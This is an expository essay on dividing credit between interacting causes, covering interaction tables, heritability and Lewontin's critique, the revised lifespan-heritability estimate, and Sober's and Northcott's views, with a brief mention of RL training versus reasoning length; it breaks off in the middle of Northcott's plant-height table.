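# Apportioning Credit Between Interacting Causes: Heritability, Growth Accounting, and RL Training Versus Reasoning Length

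## What it means to give a cause a share of an effect

Apportioning credit between causes means assigning each a fraction of the effect they produced together. The facts determine those fractions only in some cases. The geneticist Richard Lewontin illustrated this in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006) with two men building a wall. If both men lay bricks, counting the bricks each man laid gives his contribution. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, their contributions can't be separated by counting bricks or by comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks. Lewontin thought it even more absurd to ask what proportion of a plant's height comes from fertilizer and what proportion from water.

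Giving each cause a share of an effect is a different problem from finding out which of two rival causes was at work. A doctor may ask whether a patient's disorder comes from a single rare gene or from many common genes acting together with the environment. One answer excludes the other, and evidence can in principle decide between them. Everyone's height, by contrast, comes from both genes and environment. Lewontin blamed the long quarrel over nature and nurture on a confusion between the two problems.

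People still ask for shares because money and policy often seem to depend on the answer. Geneticists have wanted them for genes and environment, economists for capital and technology, and AI researchers now want them for RL training and reasoning length. In RL (reinforcement learning) training, a language model that has already been trained on text attempts problems, a verifier scores the attempts, and the training makes successful ones more likely (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Reasoning length is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model writes before and in its answer. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that this number tends to grow during RL training. A developer pays for the training once but pays for long answers at every use, so Toby Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*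 (2025), calls it critical to find out how much of the benefit comes from each.

### The two-by-two table

Whether two causes, A and B, have definite shares of an effect depends on four values of a measurable outcome v: v00 with neither cause, v10 with A alone, v01 with B alone, and v11 with both.

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| **Without A** | v00 | v01 |
| **With A** | v10 | v11 |

At most one of these states occurs in any single case, so the other three numbers have to come from elsewhere. Medical researchers can get all four from a factorial trial, in which some patients receive treatment A, some treatment B, some both and some neither. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* (2023) examines this design. The total to divide is v11 − v00. A share is the fraction of that total assigned to one cause, and the shares have to sum to one.

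Bricklayer A lays 200 bricks a day, bricklayer B lays 300, and together they lay 500. In hundreds of bricks, v00 is 0, v10 is 2, v01 is 3 and v11 is 5. If A starts first, the total goes from 0 to 2, and B then raises it to 5. If B starts first, it goes from 0 to 3, and A then raises it to 5. A adds 2 and B adds 3 in either order, so A's share is two fifths and B's is three fifths. Causes like these are *additive*, meaning that changing one has the same effect whatever the state of the other.

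Suppose instead that A mixes the mortar, B lays the bricks, and the outcome is the number of finished walls. The table is now 0, 0, 0, 1, because a wall is finished only when both men work. Whichever man we add second gets credit for the whole wall, so each man's share is either zero or one depending on the order in which we add them. This is *order dependence*, and adding the men in the order they work doesn't solve it. A mixes the mortar before B lays the bricks, so A would get no credit, even though B can't finish the wall without him.

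The two tables differ in their *interaction*, the joint effect of the causes minus the sum of their separate effects. This is (v11 − v00) − [(v10 − v00) + (v01 − v00)], which simplifies to v11 − v10 − v01 + v00. For the two bricklayers it is 5 − 2 − 3 + 0 = 0, and for mortar and bricks it is 1. The interaction also measures exactly how much a cause's contribution depends on the order of counting. A adds v10 − v00 when it comes first and v11 − v01 when it comes last, and the second amount minus the first is the interaction. The same holds for B, so the order makes no difference exactly when the interaction is zero.

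An interaction can also be negative. If either of two lit matches is enough to burn down a barn, the table is 0, 1, 1, 1, the interaction is −1, and whichever match is counted first gets all the credit.

Some rules produce a single answer in these cases. The Shapley value, for instance, averages over both orders, so it gives the mixer and the layer half a wall each. But the half comes from the decision to average, which someone could reject without getting any fact about the wall wrong.

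One could also let the fractions sum to more than one. There would be no wall without the mortar and no wall without the laying, so each man could be held fully responsible. *The causal pie model*, an article that recommends an epidemiological model to biologists, takes this approach with an example from the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman. The lights in a house shine because there is a bulb, a wire, a closed switch, a power grid and a power source. The house would be dark without any one of the five, so each is 100 percent responsible and the total is 500 percent. These percentages correctly measure how much light the house would lose if each part were removed, but they are not shares. A reader who learns that one cause is responsible for 60 percent of something will naturally assume that 40 percent is left for the others, but on Rothman's way of counting the others can add up to more than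 that.

The shares also depend on what "without" means in the table. A farmer who asks what fertilizer did for a crop may be comparing it with no fertilizer or with a cheaper brand. The state a cause is compared with is the *baseline*, and changing it can change the shares even when the causes are additive. In the bricklaying example, A lays 200 bricks and B lays 300. If the builder would have replaced A with an apprentice who lays 100, the four numbers in the table become 1, 2, 4 and 5. A now accounts for 100 of the 400 extra bricks and B for 300, so A's share drops from 40 percent to 25 percent even though A lays as many bricks as before.

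### Levels and logarithms

Shares also depend on the *scale*, the unit in which one measures the effect. Suppose a better seed and an irrigation pump each double a farm's harvest, from one tonne to two with either improvement and to four with both. In tonnes, the improvement counted first adds 1 and the other adds 2, so the seed's share is one third if it is counted first and two thirds if it is counted second. In logarithms, where equal steps stand for equal multiplications, each doubling adds the same amount in either order, so the seed and pump get half each. The interaction is 1 in tonnes and 0 in logarithms.

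Two causes may interact in both differences and ratios, but VanderWeele and Knol point out in *A Tutorial on Interaction* (2014) that if both causes affect the outcome, they must interact on at least one of these scales. With no interaction in differences, v11 = v10 + v01 − v00. With no interaction in ratios, v11 × v00 = v10 × v01. If both equations hold, substituting for v11 in the second and rearranging gives (v10 − v00) × (v01 − v00) = 0, so at least one of the causes has no effect. VanderWeele and Knol conclude that a researcher who reports an interaction on some scale, without further detail, has reported only that both causes affect the outcome.

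Their tutorial gives a made-up example in which a drug and a genotype both raise the chance of a cure. With neither, 2 percent of patients recover; with the genotype alone, 4 percent; with the drug alone, 5 percent; and with both, 10 percent. The total gain is eight percentage points. The drug adds three of them if we count it first and six if we count it last, so its share is either 37.5 or 75 percent. On a logarithmic scale the order doesn't matter, because the drug multiplies the chance of a cure by 2.5 with or without the genotype, and its share is about 57 percent.

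Sometimes a practical purpose determines which scale to use. If a hospital has only 100 doses of the drug, giving them to patients without the genotype cures three more people, and giving them to patients with it cures six more. The hospital should clearly treat the patients with the genotype, but the ratios give it no reason to, because the drug multiplies the chance of a cure by 2.5 in both groups. Comparing ratios can even lead to the wrong choice. VanderWeele and Knol lower the cure rate for treated patients with the genotype from 10 percent to 9, so that the drug multiplies their chance of a cure by only 2.25. Giving them the doses still cures five more people, against three in the other group.

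This is a convincing argument for using differences to decide who gets the drug, but it doesn't help divide the original eight points between drug and genotype, because the drug's share varies between 37.5 and 75 percent on the difference scale.

### Three questions in one

People who ask which of two causes mattered more may want to know what produced one particular outcome, what explains the differences across a population, or what would change if someone altered one of the causes. These questions can have very different answers, as they do for phenylketonuria (PKU), an inherited disorder that leads to intellectual disability. Pearce and Vandenbroucke (2019), in *Educational note*, describe PKU as the joint result of certain genes and a diet high in phenylalanine, a component of ordinary protein. The disease occurs only when both are present, which is the same 0, 0, 0, 1 pattern as in the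 mortar-and-bricks table.

For a single patient, genes and diet were both necessary, so the effect cannot be divided between them. *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006) treats it as widely accepted that crediting either genes or environment in a single case makes no sense.

Pearce and Vandenbroucke put the share of variation that genes explain across a population at virtually 100 percent. Almost everyone eats phenylalanine and few people have the relevant genes, so who falls ill depends on who has the genes. In a country where everyone had the genes and only a few people ate phenylalanine, diet would explain all the variation. The four numbers in the table would be the same, but the number of people in each cell would differ. This is why Lewontin held that an analysis of variation describes a particular population and not how the causes work.

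If the question is which cause to change, the answer is diet, because altering a patient's genes is impractical, while a diet low in phenylalanine prevents the disease. PKU is therefore both a genetic disease and an entirely preventable one.

Deciding whether something caused a particular outcome is difficult, even without asking what share it contributed. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, discuss a lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that the drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The plaintiffs had to show both that Lipitor can cause diabetes and that it had caused diabetes in particular women. The court would consider the general claim only for the highest dose, 80 milligrams, and found the individual claims unproven in the test cases.

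Dawid and Musio explain the added difficulty through one of those test cases, in which a woman named Juanita takes a drug and develops diabetes. Before starting the drug, she wants to know how likely diabetes is with it and without it, and good data on similar women can answer that. After she falls ill, she wants to know whether she would have stayed healthy without the drug, which nobody can observe. Data on other women narrow the range of possible answers but do not in general reduce it to one.

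Questions about altering a cause are easier to test, provided that everyone has the same alteration in mind. In the recent debate over social media and teenagers' mental health, the two sides have considered different alterations. American teenagers' mental health has worsened since 2012, and some researchers attribute much of the decline to the mass adoption of social media. Critics reply that in many randomized trials, people who quit for a few weeks improve only slightly, so other causes must explain most of the decline. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, objects that the trials typically had one person quit while that person's friends carried on, whereas the claim about the decline concerns a whole generation joining.

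Let A be a teenager's own use of social media, B the use by everyone around that teenager, and v the teenager's level of distress. The trials estimate v11 − v01. The claim that social media caused the decline is about v11 − v00, which could be much larger if a teenager who stays off social media still suffers from living among people who use it. Felton argues that small effects in such trials are little evidence against this claim, but does not argue that the claim is true.

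## Genes and environment: what heritability does and does not divide

Geneticists measure the relative importance of genes and environment with *heritability*, the proportion of a trait's variance in a given population that is associated with genetic differences. Variance is a measure of spread, the average squared distance between each individual's value and the population mean. If the heritability of height is 0.8, then 80 percent of the variance in height is associated with genetic differences and 20 percent with everything else. These percentages divide the variation in height among people, not the height of any one person.

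### How the analysis of variance works

Researchers usually divide these differences with *analysis of variance*, which splits the variation in a population into parts associated with each factor and with their interaction. In a simplified version of phenylketonuria, for example, people fall ill only if they have a certain genotype and eat a certain diet. Suppose that in a population of 1,000, 100 people have the genotype, 900 eat the diet, and diet is unrelated to genotype. Then 90 people have both and fall ill. If an ill person scores 1 and a healthy person 0, the mean score is 0.09.

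We then compare each group's average with that mean. People with the genotype average 0.9, because nine in ten of them eat the diet, and people without it average 0. The effect of the genotype is therefore +0.81 for those who have it and −0.09 for those who don't. People who eat the diet average 0.1, because one in ten of them has the genotype, and people who avoid it average 0. The effect of the diet is therefore +0.01 for those who eat it and −0.09 for those who don't.

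The analyst predicts each person's score by adding both effects to the mean, then assigns the actual score minus the predicted score to interaction. Someone who has the genotype but avoids the diet has a predicted score of 0.09 + 0.81 − 0.09 = 0.81. This person is healthy and scores 0, so the interaction term is −0.81. Squaring each term and averaging over all 1,000 people gives 0.0729 for genotype, 0.0009 for diet and 0.0081 for interaction. These sum to the total variance of 0.0819, of which genotype accounts for 89 percent, diet for 1 percent and interaction for 10 percent.

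The same steps work for any frequencies. If a fraction p of the population has the genotype and a fraction q eats the diet, people with the genotype average q and the rest average 0, so the variance between the two groups is q²p(1 − p). The total variance is pq(1 − pq). Dividing one by the other gives the genetic share, and the remaining shares follow in the same way:

- Genotype: q(1 − p) / (1 − pq)
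- Diet: p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)
- Interaction: (1 − p)(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

| Have the genotype | Eat the diet | Fall ill | Genetic share | Diet's share | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 9% | 89% | 1% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% | 1% | 89% | 10% |

The disease works the same way in all three populations. The first and last even have the same number of ill people, yet the genetic share falls from 89 percent in the first to about 1 percent in the last.

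Researchers who study human traits rarely know which genotypes and environments matter, so they compare relatives instead of sorting people into groups like these. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* sets out the standard calculation. If A is the genetic share of the variance and C is the share that comes from growing up in the same home, the correlation is A + C between identical twins and A/2 + C between fraternal twins. Subtracting the second from the first gives A/2, and doubling that gives A, the heritability. If the correlations for height are 0.95 and 0.55, the heritability is 2 × (0.95 − 0.55) = 0.8.

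This calculation is called Falconer's formula, after the geneticist Douglas Falconer. It has no term for interaction, either among genes or between genes and environment. Falconer rejected it because it leaves out non-additive genetic effects.

### Lewontin's objections

Geneticists wanted to know how much of a person's trait comes from genes. That question has no answer when causes interact, so they asked instead how closely people's deviations from the average are associated with their genotypes. Lewontin complained that they had made this switch "almost without noticing it". In the first population above, the answer to the new question is 89 percent, but that doesn't make any one patient's illness 89 percent genetic.

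He also objected that the method expresses every effect in units of the trait. In the first population, the diet's effect is only +0.01 for the people who eat it. That could be because nearly everyone eats the same thing or because diet makes no difference to most people, and the variance is the same either way. Someone planning to change the diet needs to know which, because a new diet could do a great deal of good if diets hardly vary but people respond strongly to them.

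Lewontin wanted geneticists to study the *norm of reaction* instead, which is a curve showing the trait that a genotype produces in each environment. In the diet example, the line for people with the genotype rises from 0 without the diet to 1 with it, and the line for everyone else stays at 0. Both lines are the same in every row of the table.

Norms of reaction can also cross. Lewontin imagined two genotypes whose trait increases with temperature, one more steeply than the other, so that the lines cross in the middle of the range. Averaged over all temperatures, the two genotypes have the same trait value. But if most of the population lives in the cold, one genotype consistently has the higher trait value, and an analysis of variance will show a strong genetic effect and very little interaction.

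To show that real norms cross, Lewontin plotted data that Theodosius Dobzhansky and Boris Spassky published in 1944 on the survival of fruit-fly larvae at 16.5, 21 and 25.5 degrees Celsius. Each line represented flies with two identical copies of a chromosome from a wild population. A few genotypes survived badly at every temperature. Most did much better at some temperatures than at others, and their lines crossed, so the best genotype at one temperature was often not the best at another. Flies with two identical copies of a whole chromosome are unusual in nature, so the plot is better evidence that norms can cross than of how often they do.

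*The Intelligence of Heritability* (Wahlsten, 1994) describes another example, from early behaviour genetics. In 1942 John Paul Scott reported that mice of one inbred strain, C57BL, never attacked an intruder, while mice of another, C3H, usually started a fight. Benson Ginsburg, studying the same strains in a different laboratory, found that C57BL mice always defeated C3H mice. Ginsburg later traced the discrepancy to small differences in how the two laboratories handled the mice before weaning.

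Lewontin called the analysis of variance "local" because its result holds for one population at one time. He added that it can't predict what would happen if one source of variation were removed. The psychologist Arthur Jensen had described genetic variance as the variation that would be left if everyone had the same environment. Lewontin replied that the amount left would depend on which environment everyone had.

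Diet accounts for 89 percent of the variance in the table's third population, but the effect of making diet uniform depends on which diet everyone eats. If nobody eats the harmful diet, the variance falls to zero. If everybody eats it, the 90 percent with the genotype all fall ill, and the variance rises from 0.082 to 0.09.

### The case for assuming that effects add up

Lewontin allowed an exception for cases where genes and environment are additive. The difference between two genotypes is then the same in every environment, so a geneticist who measures it in one population knows it for all of them. Heritability, the share of variance that genes account for, can still change with how common each genotype and environment is. Suppose a genotype adds 10 centimetres to a plant's height and a fertilizer adds another 10, whatever the state of the other. Genes account for 74 percent of the variance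 if half the plants have the genotype and a tenth get the fertilizer, but only 26 percent if those proportions are swapped.

Researchers have nevertheless given several reasons for assuming additivity, and Lewontin answered four of them. One is that additivity is the simplest hypothesis. He called this a prejudice, because the importance of interactions depends on the system and on how far it has developed. For example, natural selection uses up additive genetic variance as a population approaches equilibrium, leaving mostly interaction variance. Another reason is that an additive model is a first approximation, like the first term of a Taylor series, which approximates a curve by a straight line. But the line is accurate only near the point where it touches the curve, and an additive model is likewise reliable only for small departures from the present population, so it does not help in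 evaluating a large change.

A third argument is that researchers have looked for interactions and found only small ones. Lewontin answered that researchers who study a narrow range of environments miss interactions that would show up over a wider one. The diet example supports him, since interaction accounts for only 10 percent of the variance in the first population even though nobody there falls ill from genotype or diet alone.

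Finally, Lewontin thought that some people assumed additivity because it suited them. Jensen had drawn hypothetical norms of reaction for IQ as lines that never cross and spread apart as the environment improves, which would mean that better schools widen the gaps between children. Lewontin wrote that there was not "a scintilla of evidence" for the drawing. The lack of evidence is the better objection, because an assumption that suits someone can still be true.

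Interactions are also hard to detect statistically. *Insensitivity of the analysis of variance to heredity-environment interaction* (1990), also by Wahlsten, argues that researchers often conclude that two factors are additive after a test that had little chance of detecting an interaction. Suppose an enriched cage raises one strain's test score by 10 points and another's by 5. Detecting the first strain's gain requires comparing two group averages, but detecting the interaction requires comparing the two gains, which involves four averages and so doubles the sampling variance. The difference between the gains is also only 5 points, half the first strain's gain, which quadruples the sample needed. Detecting the interaction therefore takes eight times as many mice per group.

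Wahlsten ran into this problem in an experiment on 337 mice, about 21 per group, which tested whether the mother's environment affects inbred mice more than hybrids. He calculated that if the effect on hybrids was half as large, 12 mice per group would be enough to detect a difference between two inbred strains, but detecting the interaction between genotype and the environment after birth would take 80, about four times as many as his grant could pay for. Most of the interactions he tested were not statistically significant, but in a sample of that size this is weak evidence that they were absent.

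### What heritability is good for

None of these objections applies to the way breeders use heritability. Suppose the first row of the table describes a crop grown from cuttings, and a blight strikes only plants that have a certain genotype and stand in wet soil. Out of 1,000 plants, 100 have the genotype, 900 stand in wet soil and 90 have the blight. The farmer takes cuttings only from the 910 healthy plants. Ten of these have the genotype, so about 1.1 percent of the new crop will have it. If nine in ten of the new plants again stand in wet soil, about 1 percent will get the blight.

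The parents' blight rate was 9 percentage points below the old crop's average, and the new crop's rate is 8 points below it. The new crop has kept 89 percent of the parents' advantage, which equals the heritability. In the third population the same calculation gives about 1 percent, so taking cuttings from healthy plants would barely reduce blight. Breeders write this as h² = R/S, where S is the difference between the selected parents and the original population's average, and R is the difference between the next generation and that same average. Heritability predicts the new crop's improvement here because the farmer changes only which plants reproduce and leaves the mix of soils alone.

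Animals that reproduce sexually pass on genes but not whole combinations of genes, so their breeders use *narrow* heritability, which counts only additive genetic variance. Lewontin accepted selection as a legitimate use of heritability but thought this use unimportant for humans, whose societies change far faster than their genes.

William Hill, Michael Goddard and Peter Visscher argued in 2008 that most genetic variance is additive. Their claim is about how genes combine with one another, so it would not settle how genes combine with diets. It also doesn't mean that genes act separately. Suppose the second cause in the example is another gene instead of a diet, in an organism with one copy of each, and harm still requires both variants. If each harmful variant has a frequency of 90 percent, the formula for interaction gives 5 percent, so 95 percent of the genetic variance is additive. If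 each has a frequency of 10 percent, interaction accounts for 82 percent. This supports Wen Huang and Trudy Mackay's 2016 argument that researchers cannot use the components of a trait's variance to infer how genes produce the trait.

Some philosophers have defended heritability as a causal measure, within limits. Bourrat (2019), in *Heritability, causal influence and locality*, builds on work by Gry Oftedal and on the view that one thing causes another if intervening on the first would change the second. On this reading, heritability is the fraction of a trait's variance that comes from differences in genotype, within the range of genotypes a population contains. In Bourrat's example, only one of four genotypes raises the risk of skin cancer. The heritability of skin cancer is zero in a population without that genotype and positive in a population with it, and Bourrat regards both figures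 as correct.

Bourrat agrees that heritability is local but, like Neven Sesardic before him, does not consider this fatal. He argues that if dependence on background conditions disqualified a causal claim, scientists would have to give up most causal claims outside fundamental physics. For example, fewer than 40 percent of the findings in a large test of psychological research could be replicated, and he suggests this is partly because effects depend on background conditions that differ from study to study. He recommends stating the population along with the claim.

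Bourrat's reading fits the diet example, where differences in genotype cause most of the differences in illness in the first population and almost none in the third. The comparison with other sciences is less convincing, because researchers elsewhere usually report how much an outcome changes when a cause changes. For additive causes, that figure is the same in every population, like the 10 centimetres in the plant example, while heritability varies between 74 and 26 percent. Bourrat concedes that a positive heritability shows only that a causal link exists, not how large it is or how easily it breaks.

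### Why the heritability of lifespan doubled

The same dependence explains a recent revision to the estimated heritability of human lifespan. Twin studies had typically estimated it at 20 to 25 percent, and two studies of very large family trees had estimated it at 6 to 16 percent. Shenhar, Pridham and colleagues (2026) more than doubled the usual figure in *Heritability of intrinsic human life span is about 50%*, largely by reanalysing other researchers' published twin data.

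Shenhar and colleagues argued that deaths from external causes, such as accidents, murders and infections, had hidden the influence of genes. Such deaths were common among the twins in these studies, many of whom were born in the nineteenth century. The records had too little information about causes of death to exclude external deaths directly, so the researchers used mathematical models. Each model divides a person's risk of dying in a given year into an external part, which is the same for everyone at every age, and an internal part, which rises with age and varies with the person's genes.

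They used two models of ageing. One is a flexible curve for death rates, and the other describes damage that builds up faster than the body can remove it. They fitted both models to the death rates of the relevant countries and adjusted the amount of genetic variation until simulated twins had lifespans as similar as those of the real twins. Then they set the external risk to zero, left everything else unchanged and applied Falconer's formula to the simulated lifespans.

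| Data | Born | Pairs | Heritability before removal | After removal, damage model | After removal, fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish twins | 1870–1900 | 2,872 | 23% | 57% | 47% |
| Swedish twins | 1886–1925 | 9,880 | 35% | 56% | 56% |
| Swedish twins, some raised apart | 1900–1935 | 1,042 | 33% | 53% | 47% |

A model based on 2,092 siblings of American centenarians gave 62 and 45 percent. The combined estimate was 55 percent.

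External deaths lower the heritability of lifespan in two ways. They make the lifespans of identical twins differ more, since one twin may drown at 20 while the other lives to 80. They also bring the average lifespans of different genetic groups closer together, because a gene that slows ageing doesn't help someone who dies of typhoid at 25. In a simulation with three genetic groups, adding an external risk of 3 deaths per 1,000 people a year cut the correlation between identical twins' lifespans from 0.37 to 0.13.

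This interaction resembles the one in the diet example, with escape from external death in place of the diet. Genes for slow ageing make a difference only to people who live long enough to age, so the genetic share rises as more people do. But Shenhar and colleagues found that heritability falls if internal mortality declines while external mortality stays the same. A drug that slowed everyone's ageing could therefore make lifespan less heritable.

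Part of this effect is visible in the records. Shenhar and colleagues split the later Swedish twins into three groups by year of birth. External mortality in the latest group was about a third of that in the earliest, and uncorrected heritability was roughly twice as high. However, external deaths probably don't explain the whole gap between 6 and 55 percent. Shenhar and colleagues also attribute the low family-tree estimates to self-reported data, patterns in who married whom, and the mixing of people from different regions over some 300 years.

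The environment changed between the Swedish birth groups, but the old and new estimates for the Danish twins are based on the same genes and deaths and differ only in what they measure. The old estimate is for how the twins actually died, and the new one is for how they would have died if nothing external had killed them. Shenhar and colleagues explicitly define the new quantity as the heritability of "intrinsic" lifespan, for people who reach the age of 15 and face no external mortality, and they point out that heritability is not a fixed quantity like the gravitational constant.

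Some readers objected to the presentation more than to the model. In *Heritability of human life span is about 50% when heritability is redefined*, the blogger dynomight criticized the paper's full title for calling car accidents a "confounding factor", because people do die in them. In Scientific American's *How long you live may depend much more on your genes*, the Danish epidemiologist Kaare Christensen said that 25 and 55 percent don't conflict because they measure different things. Uri Alon, the senior author, replied that the higher number is more relevant to people born today, since deaths from external causes have become much rarer.

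Alon's reply is about an actual population, so we can test it with the model. dynomight assumed that external causes now kill about 1 in 1,000 people a year, and read a heritability of 35 to 45 percent off the published curves. The true heritability may be a little higher, because Shenhar and colleagues describe present external mortality as nearly ten times lower than in the historical groups, which for the Danish twins would mean about half the risk dynomight assumed. But the 55 percent figure is for an external risk of zero, which no population has reached.

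A more technical criticism is that the model assumes everyone faces the same external risk, though some people may inherit a weakness to infection, for instance. *Omitted familial extrinsic risk inflates inferred intrinsic lifespan heritability*, a preprint from April 2026, used simulations to show that the model would wrongly count such inherited risks as differences in ageing. This made it overestimate heritability by about 9 percentage points on average, with a range of 3 to 19 depending on how strongly people inherit these risks and how closely the risks are associated with fast ageing. If people who age slowly were the most exposed to external dangers, the model could underestimate heritability instead. Detailed records of causes of death would help settle the matter.

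Shenhar and colleagues support their estimate with an earlier study that found the lifespans of laboratory mice to be 38 to 55 percent heritable. But estimates for mice also vary. *Genetic correlation-guided mega-analysis of DO mice provides mechanistic insight and candidate genes* reports about 11, 13 and 24 percent from three studies of genetically diverse mice. *Dynamics of genetic and somatic trade-offs in ageing and mortality* followed 29 regions of the mouse genome that affect lifespan. In males, these regions explained 40 percent of the variance at first, 30 percent among mice that survived to 500 days and 50 percent among the oldest survivors. In females, they explained 27 percent for most of the period. Agreement with one group of mice is therefore weak evidence for the human figure.

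Much of the public discussion left out the condition under which the new figure holds. The Weizmann Institute of Science, where Alon works, announced that genetics accounts for about 50 percent of the variation in human lifespan, without the word "intrinsic". Taylor (2026), in *There's now one factor that decides more of your lifespan than anything*, said that 55 percent of our lifespan is down to good genetics. Taken literally, that would give genes 44 years of an 80-year life. Scientific American described exercise, sleep and diet as contributing "only" 45 percent, although that remainder also includes chance events in the body and non-additive genetic effects. The same article notes that healthy habits can add ten years or more to a life, which is compatible with any of these heritabilities.

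The higher estimate does have a practical use. Beckwith, in *The heritability of human lifespan is roughly 50%*, quotes a commentary by Daniela Bakula and Morten Scheibye-Knudsen, who say the estimate strengthens the case for large searches for genes that affect longevity. This is reasonable, because someone looking for genes that affect ageing has good reason to exclude deaths from causes like drowning or typhoid.

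### Genes that act through the environment

An inherited weakness to infection is hard to classify as internal or external, because the gene does harm through something in the environment. Lewontin described a more troubling case, in which genes affect how the body processes the amino acid tryptophan, which in turn affects skin pigment. Employers may then refuse to hire people because of their skin colour, so those people earn less. An analysis of variance would show only that economic success is heritable.

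This case can have the same structure as the diet example. Suppose people lose income only if they have dark skin and meet an employer who discriminates. If every employer discriminates, q is 1, and the formula gives a genetic share of 100 percent. If employers stopped discriminating, nobody would lose income in this way, though nobody's genes would have changed.

Before that change, genes would still cause the loss of income. Someone born with different genes for skin colour would have earned more, which satisfies the definition of a cause that Bourrat uses. But it would be wrong to conclude that the cause lies in the worker's abilities, or that changing employers' behaviour would not help.

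Better data on families don't remove this difficulty. Turkheimer (2026), in *Yengo et al on within-pair heritability*, discusses a study that estimated the heritability of 14 traits from 500,000 pairs of siblings. Most of the traits were heritable by the study's own standards, but birth weight, number of children, physical activity and handedness were not. Comparing siblings helps rule out differences between families, such as wealth or neighbourhood, that can make a trait look more genetic than it is. But siblings can differ in skin colour, and if an employer prefers the lighter-skinned one, the resulting difference in income will still count as genetic.

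## Forces on a particle and a person's height: when a single effect can be divided

Heritability divides the variation in height among many people, but not the height of any one of them. By contrast, if gravity and an electric field both act on a single particle, physicists can work out how much of its acceleration comes from each. In *Apportioning causal responsibility* (1988, reprinted 1994), the philosopher Elliott Sober tried to explain why a person's height can't be divided this way.

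Physicists calculate the gravitational force from masses and distances, using Newton's law of gravity, and separately calculate the electrical force from charges and distances, using Coulomb's law. Dividing each force by the particle's mass gives the acceleration it produces. Suppose gravity alone would accelerate a particle downwards at 10 metres per second per second, and electricity alone at 2. Together they accelerate it at 12, so the two-by-two table is 0, 10, 2, 12. The interaction is zero, and gravity's share is five sixths whichever force is added first.

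Each force's contribution is definite even when its share of the total is awkward to interpret. If the electrical force points upwards instead, gravity contributes 10 to the downward acceleration and electricity contributes −2. The total is 8, so gravity's share is 125 percent.

### Contribution and difference

Sober distinguished how much a cause *contributed* to an effect from how much *difference* it made. For the particle, the two amounts are equal. Gravity contributes 10, and without it the acceleration would be 10 lower.

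In other cases the answers differ. In one of Sober's examples, Sherlock Holmes shoots Moriarty dead, but Watson would have shot him if Holmes had not. Holmes's shot killed Moriarty, yet it made no difference to whether he died. Likewise, the bricklayer whom an apprentice could have replaced lays 200 bricks but makes a difference of only 100.

Sober thought that we can say what difference a person's genes made to her height, once we say whom we are comparing her with, but not how much they contributed. His example placed a woman called Jane in a table of three genotypes and three environments. The version below uses made-up heights in centimetres.

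| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Genotype 1** | 160 | 170 | 170 |
| **Genotype 2** | 160 | 170 (Jane) | 170 |
| **Genotype 3** | 170 | 180 | 180 |

Suppose Jane belongs to a population that contains only genotypes 1 and 2 and environments 1 and 2. Everyone in environment 1 is 160 centimetres tall and everyone in environment 2 is 170, whatever their genes. An analysis of variance would attribute all the variation in height to the environment.

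In a second population, with genotypes 2 and 3 and environments 2 and 3, everyone with genotype 2 is 170 centimetres tall and everyone with genotype 3 is 180, whatever their environment. Genes therefore account for all the variation in height. Jane has the same genes, upbringing and height in both populations, so neither result explains how she herself came to be 170 centimetres tall.

Sober called the answer for the particle *local* because it depends only on the particle and the forces acting on it, whereas the answer for Jane depends on other people. He accepted that her genes are a cause of her height even in the population where they make no difference, just as Holmes's shot caused Moriarty's death.

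### A common currency

Sober's explanation was that gravity and electricity both contribute a common quantity, force, while genes and environment do not. He imagined a world in which they did, where bodies grew by accumulating "height particles", some supplied by genes and the rest by the environment. If Jane's genes supplied 100 particles of one centimetre each and her environment supplied 70, then 100 of her 170 centimetres would come from her genes, and we could find that out without looking at other people. Real genes affect how the body uses food, among other things, rather than supplying centimetres of their own.

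Sober's example of a cannon shot shows that the problem with Jane can arise even when the physics is fully understood. On level ground and without air resistance, a ball fired at speed v and angle θ travels v² sin(2θ)/g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 100 metres per second and 45 degrees, it travels about 1,020 metres. Physicists can calculate the distance for any other speed and angle, but they can't say how many of the 1,020 metres came from the speed and how many from the angle. With no speed the ball goes nowhere, and with no upward angle it is on the ground from the start. The distance is therefore 0 with neither, 0 with either one alone, and 1,020 metres with both, the same pattern as for mortar and bricks.

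Sober also argued that additivity is neither sufficient nor necessary for a local answer. He therefore rejected the explanation that the two cases differ because forces are additive while genes and environment interact.

The height table shows why additivity isn't sufficient. Moving from environment 1 to environment 2 adds 10 centimetres with every genotype, and moving from genotype 2 to genotype 3 adds 10 in every environment, so the effects are additive. We could account for Jane's height by assigning 100 centimetres to genotype 2 and 70 to environment 2. But we could also add 50 to the number for every genotype and subtract 50 from the number for every environment. Jane's genes would then get 150 centimetres and her environment 20, and every height in the table would stay the same. The bricklayers' table avoids this problem because it includes a state in which neither man works and there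 are no bricks, while the height table has no row for a Jane without genes.

Additivity isn't necessary either. Suppose the two bricklayers race each other when they work side by side. Alone, A lays 200 bricks and B lays 300, but together A lays 250 and B lays 350. The table in hundreds of bricks is now 0, 2, 3, 6, which isn't additive because 2 and 3 don't sum to 6. The total can still be divided by counting the bricks each man laid. A laid 250 of the 600, although his presence raised the total by 300, because B laid 50 more than he would have alone. Working out this division requires seeing who laid each brick, since the four totals in the table are not enough.

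### Northcott's reply

The philosopher Robert Northcott thinks that credit for a single plant's height can be divided after all, as long as we name a baseline. Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, defines the strength of a cause as

E(C1 & W) − E(C0 & W).

Here C1 is the actual state of the cause, C0 is the baseline, W is the background conditions, and E is the level of the effect in each case. W has to be the same in both terms, as in a controlled experiment, because otherwise the result would include the effect of whatever else had changed.

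He illustrates this with fictional plant heights, in arbitrary units, for three breeds and three fertilizers.

| | Expensive fertilizer | Average fertilizer | Cheap fertilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Genetically modified breed** | 85 | 55 | 25 |
| **Normal breed** | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| **Old breed** | 75 | 45 | 15 |

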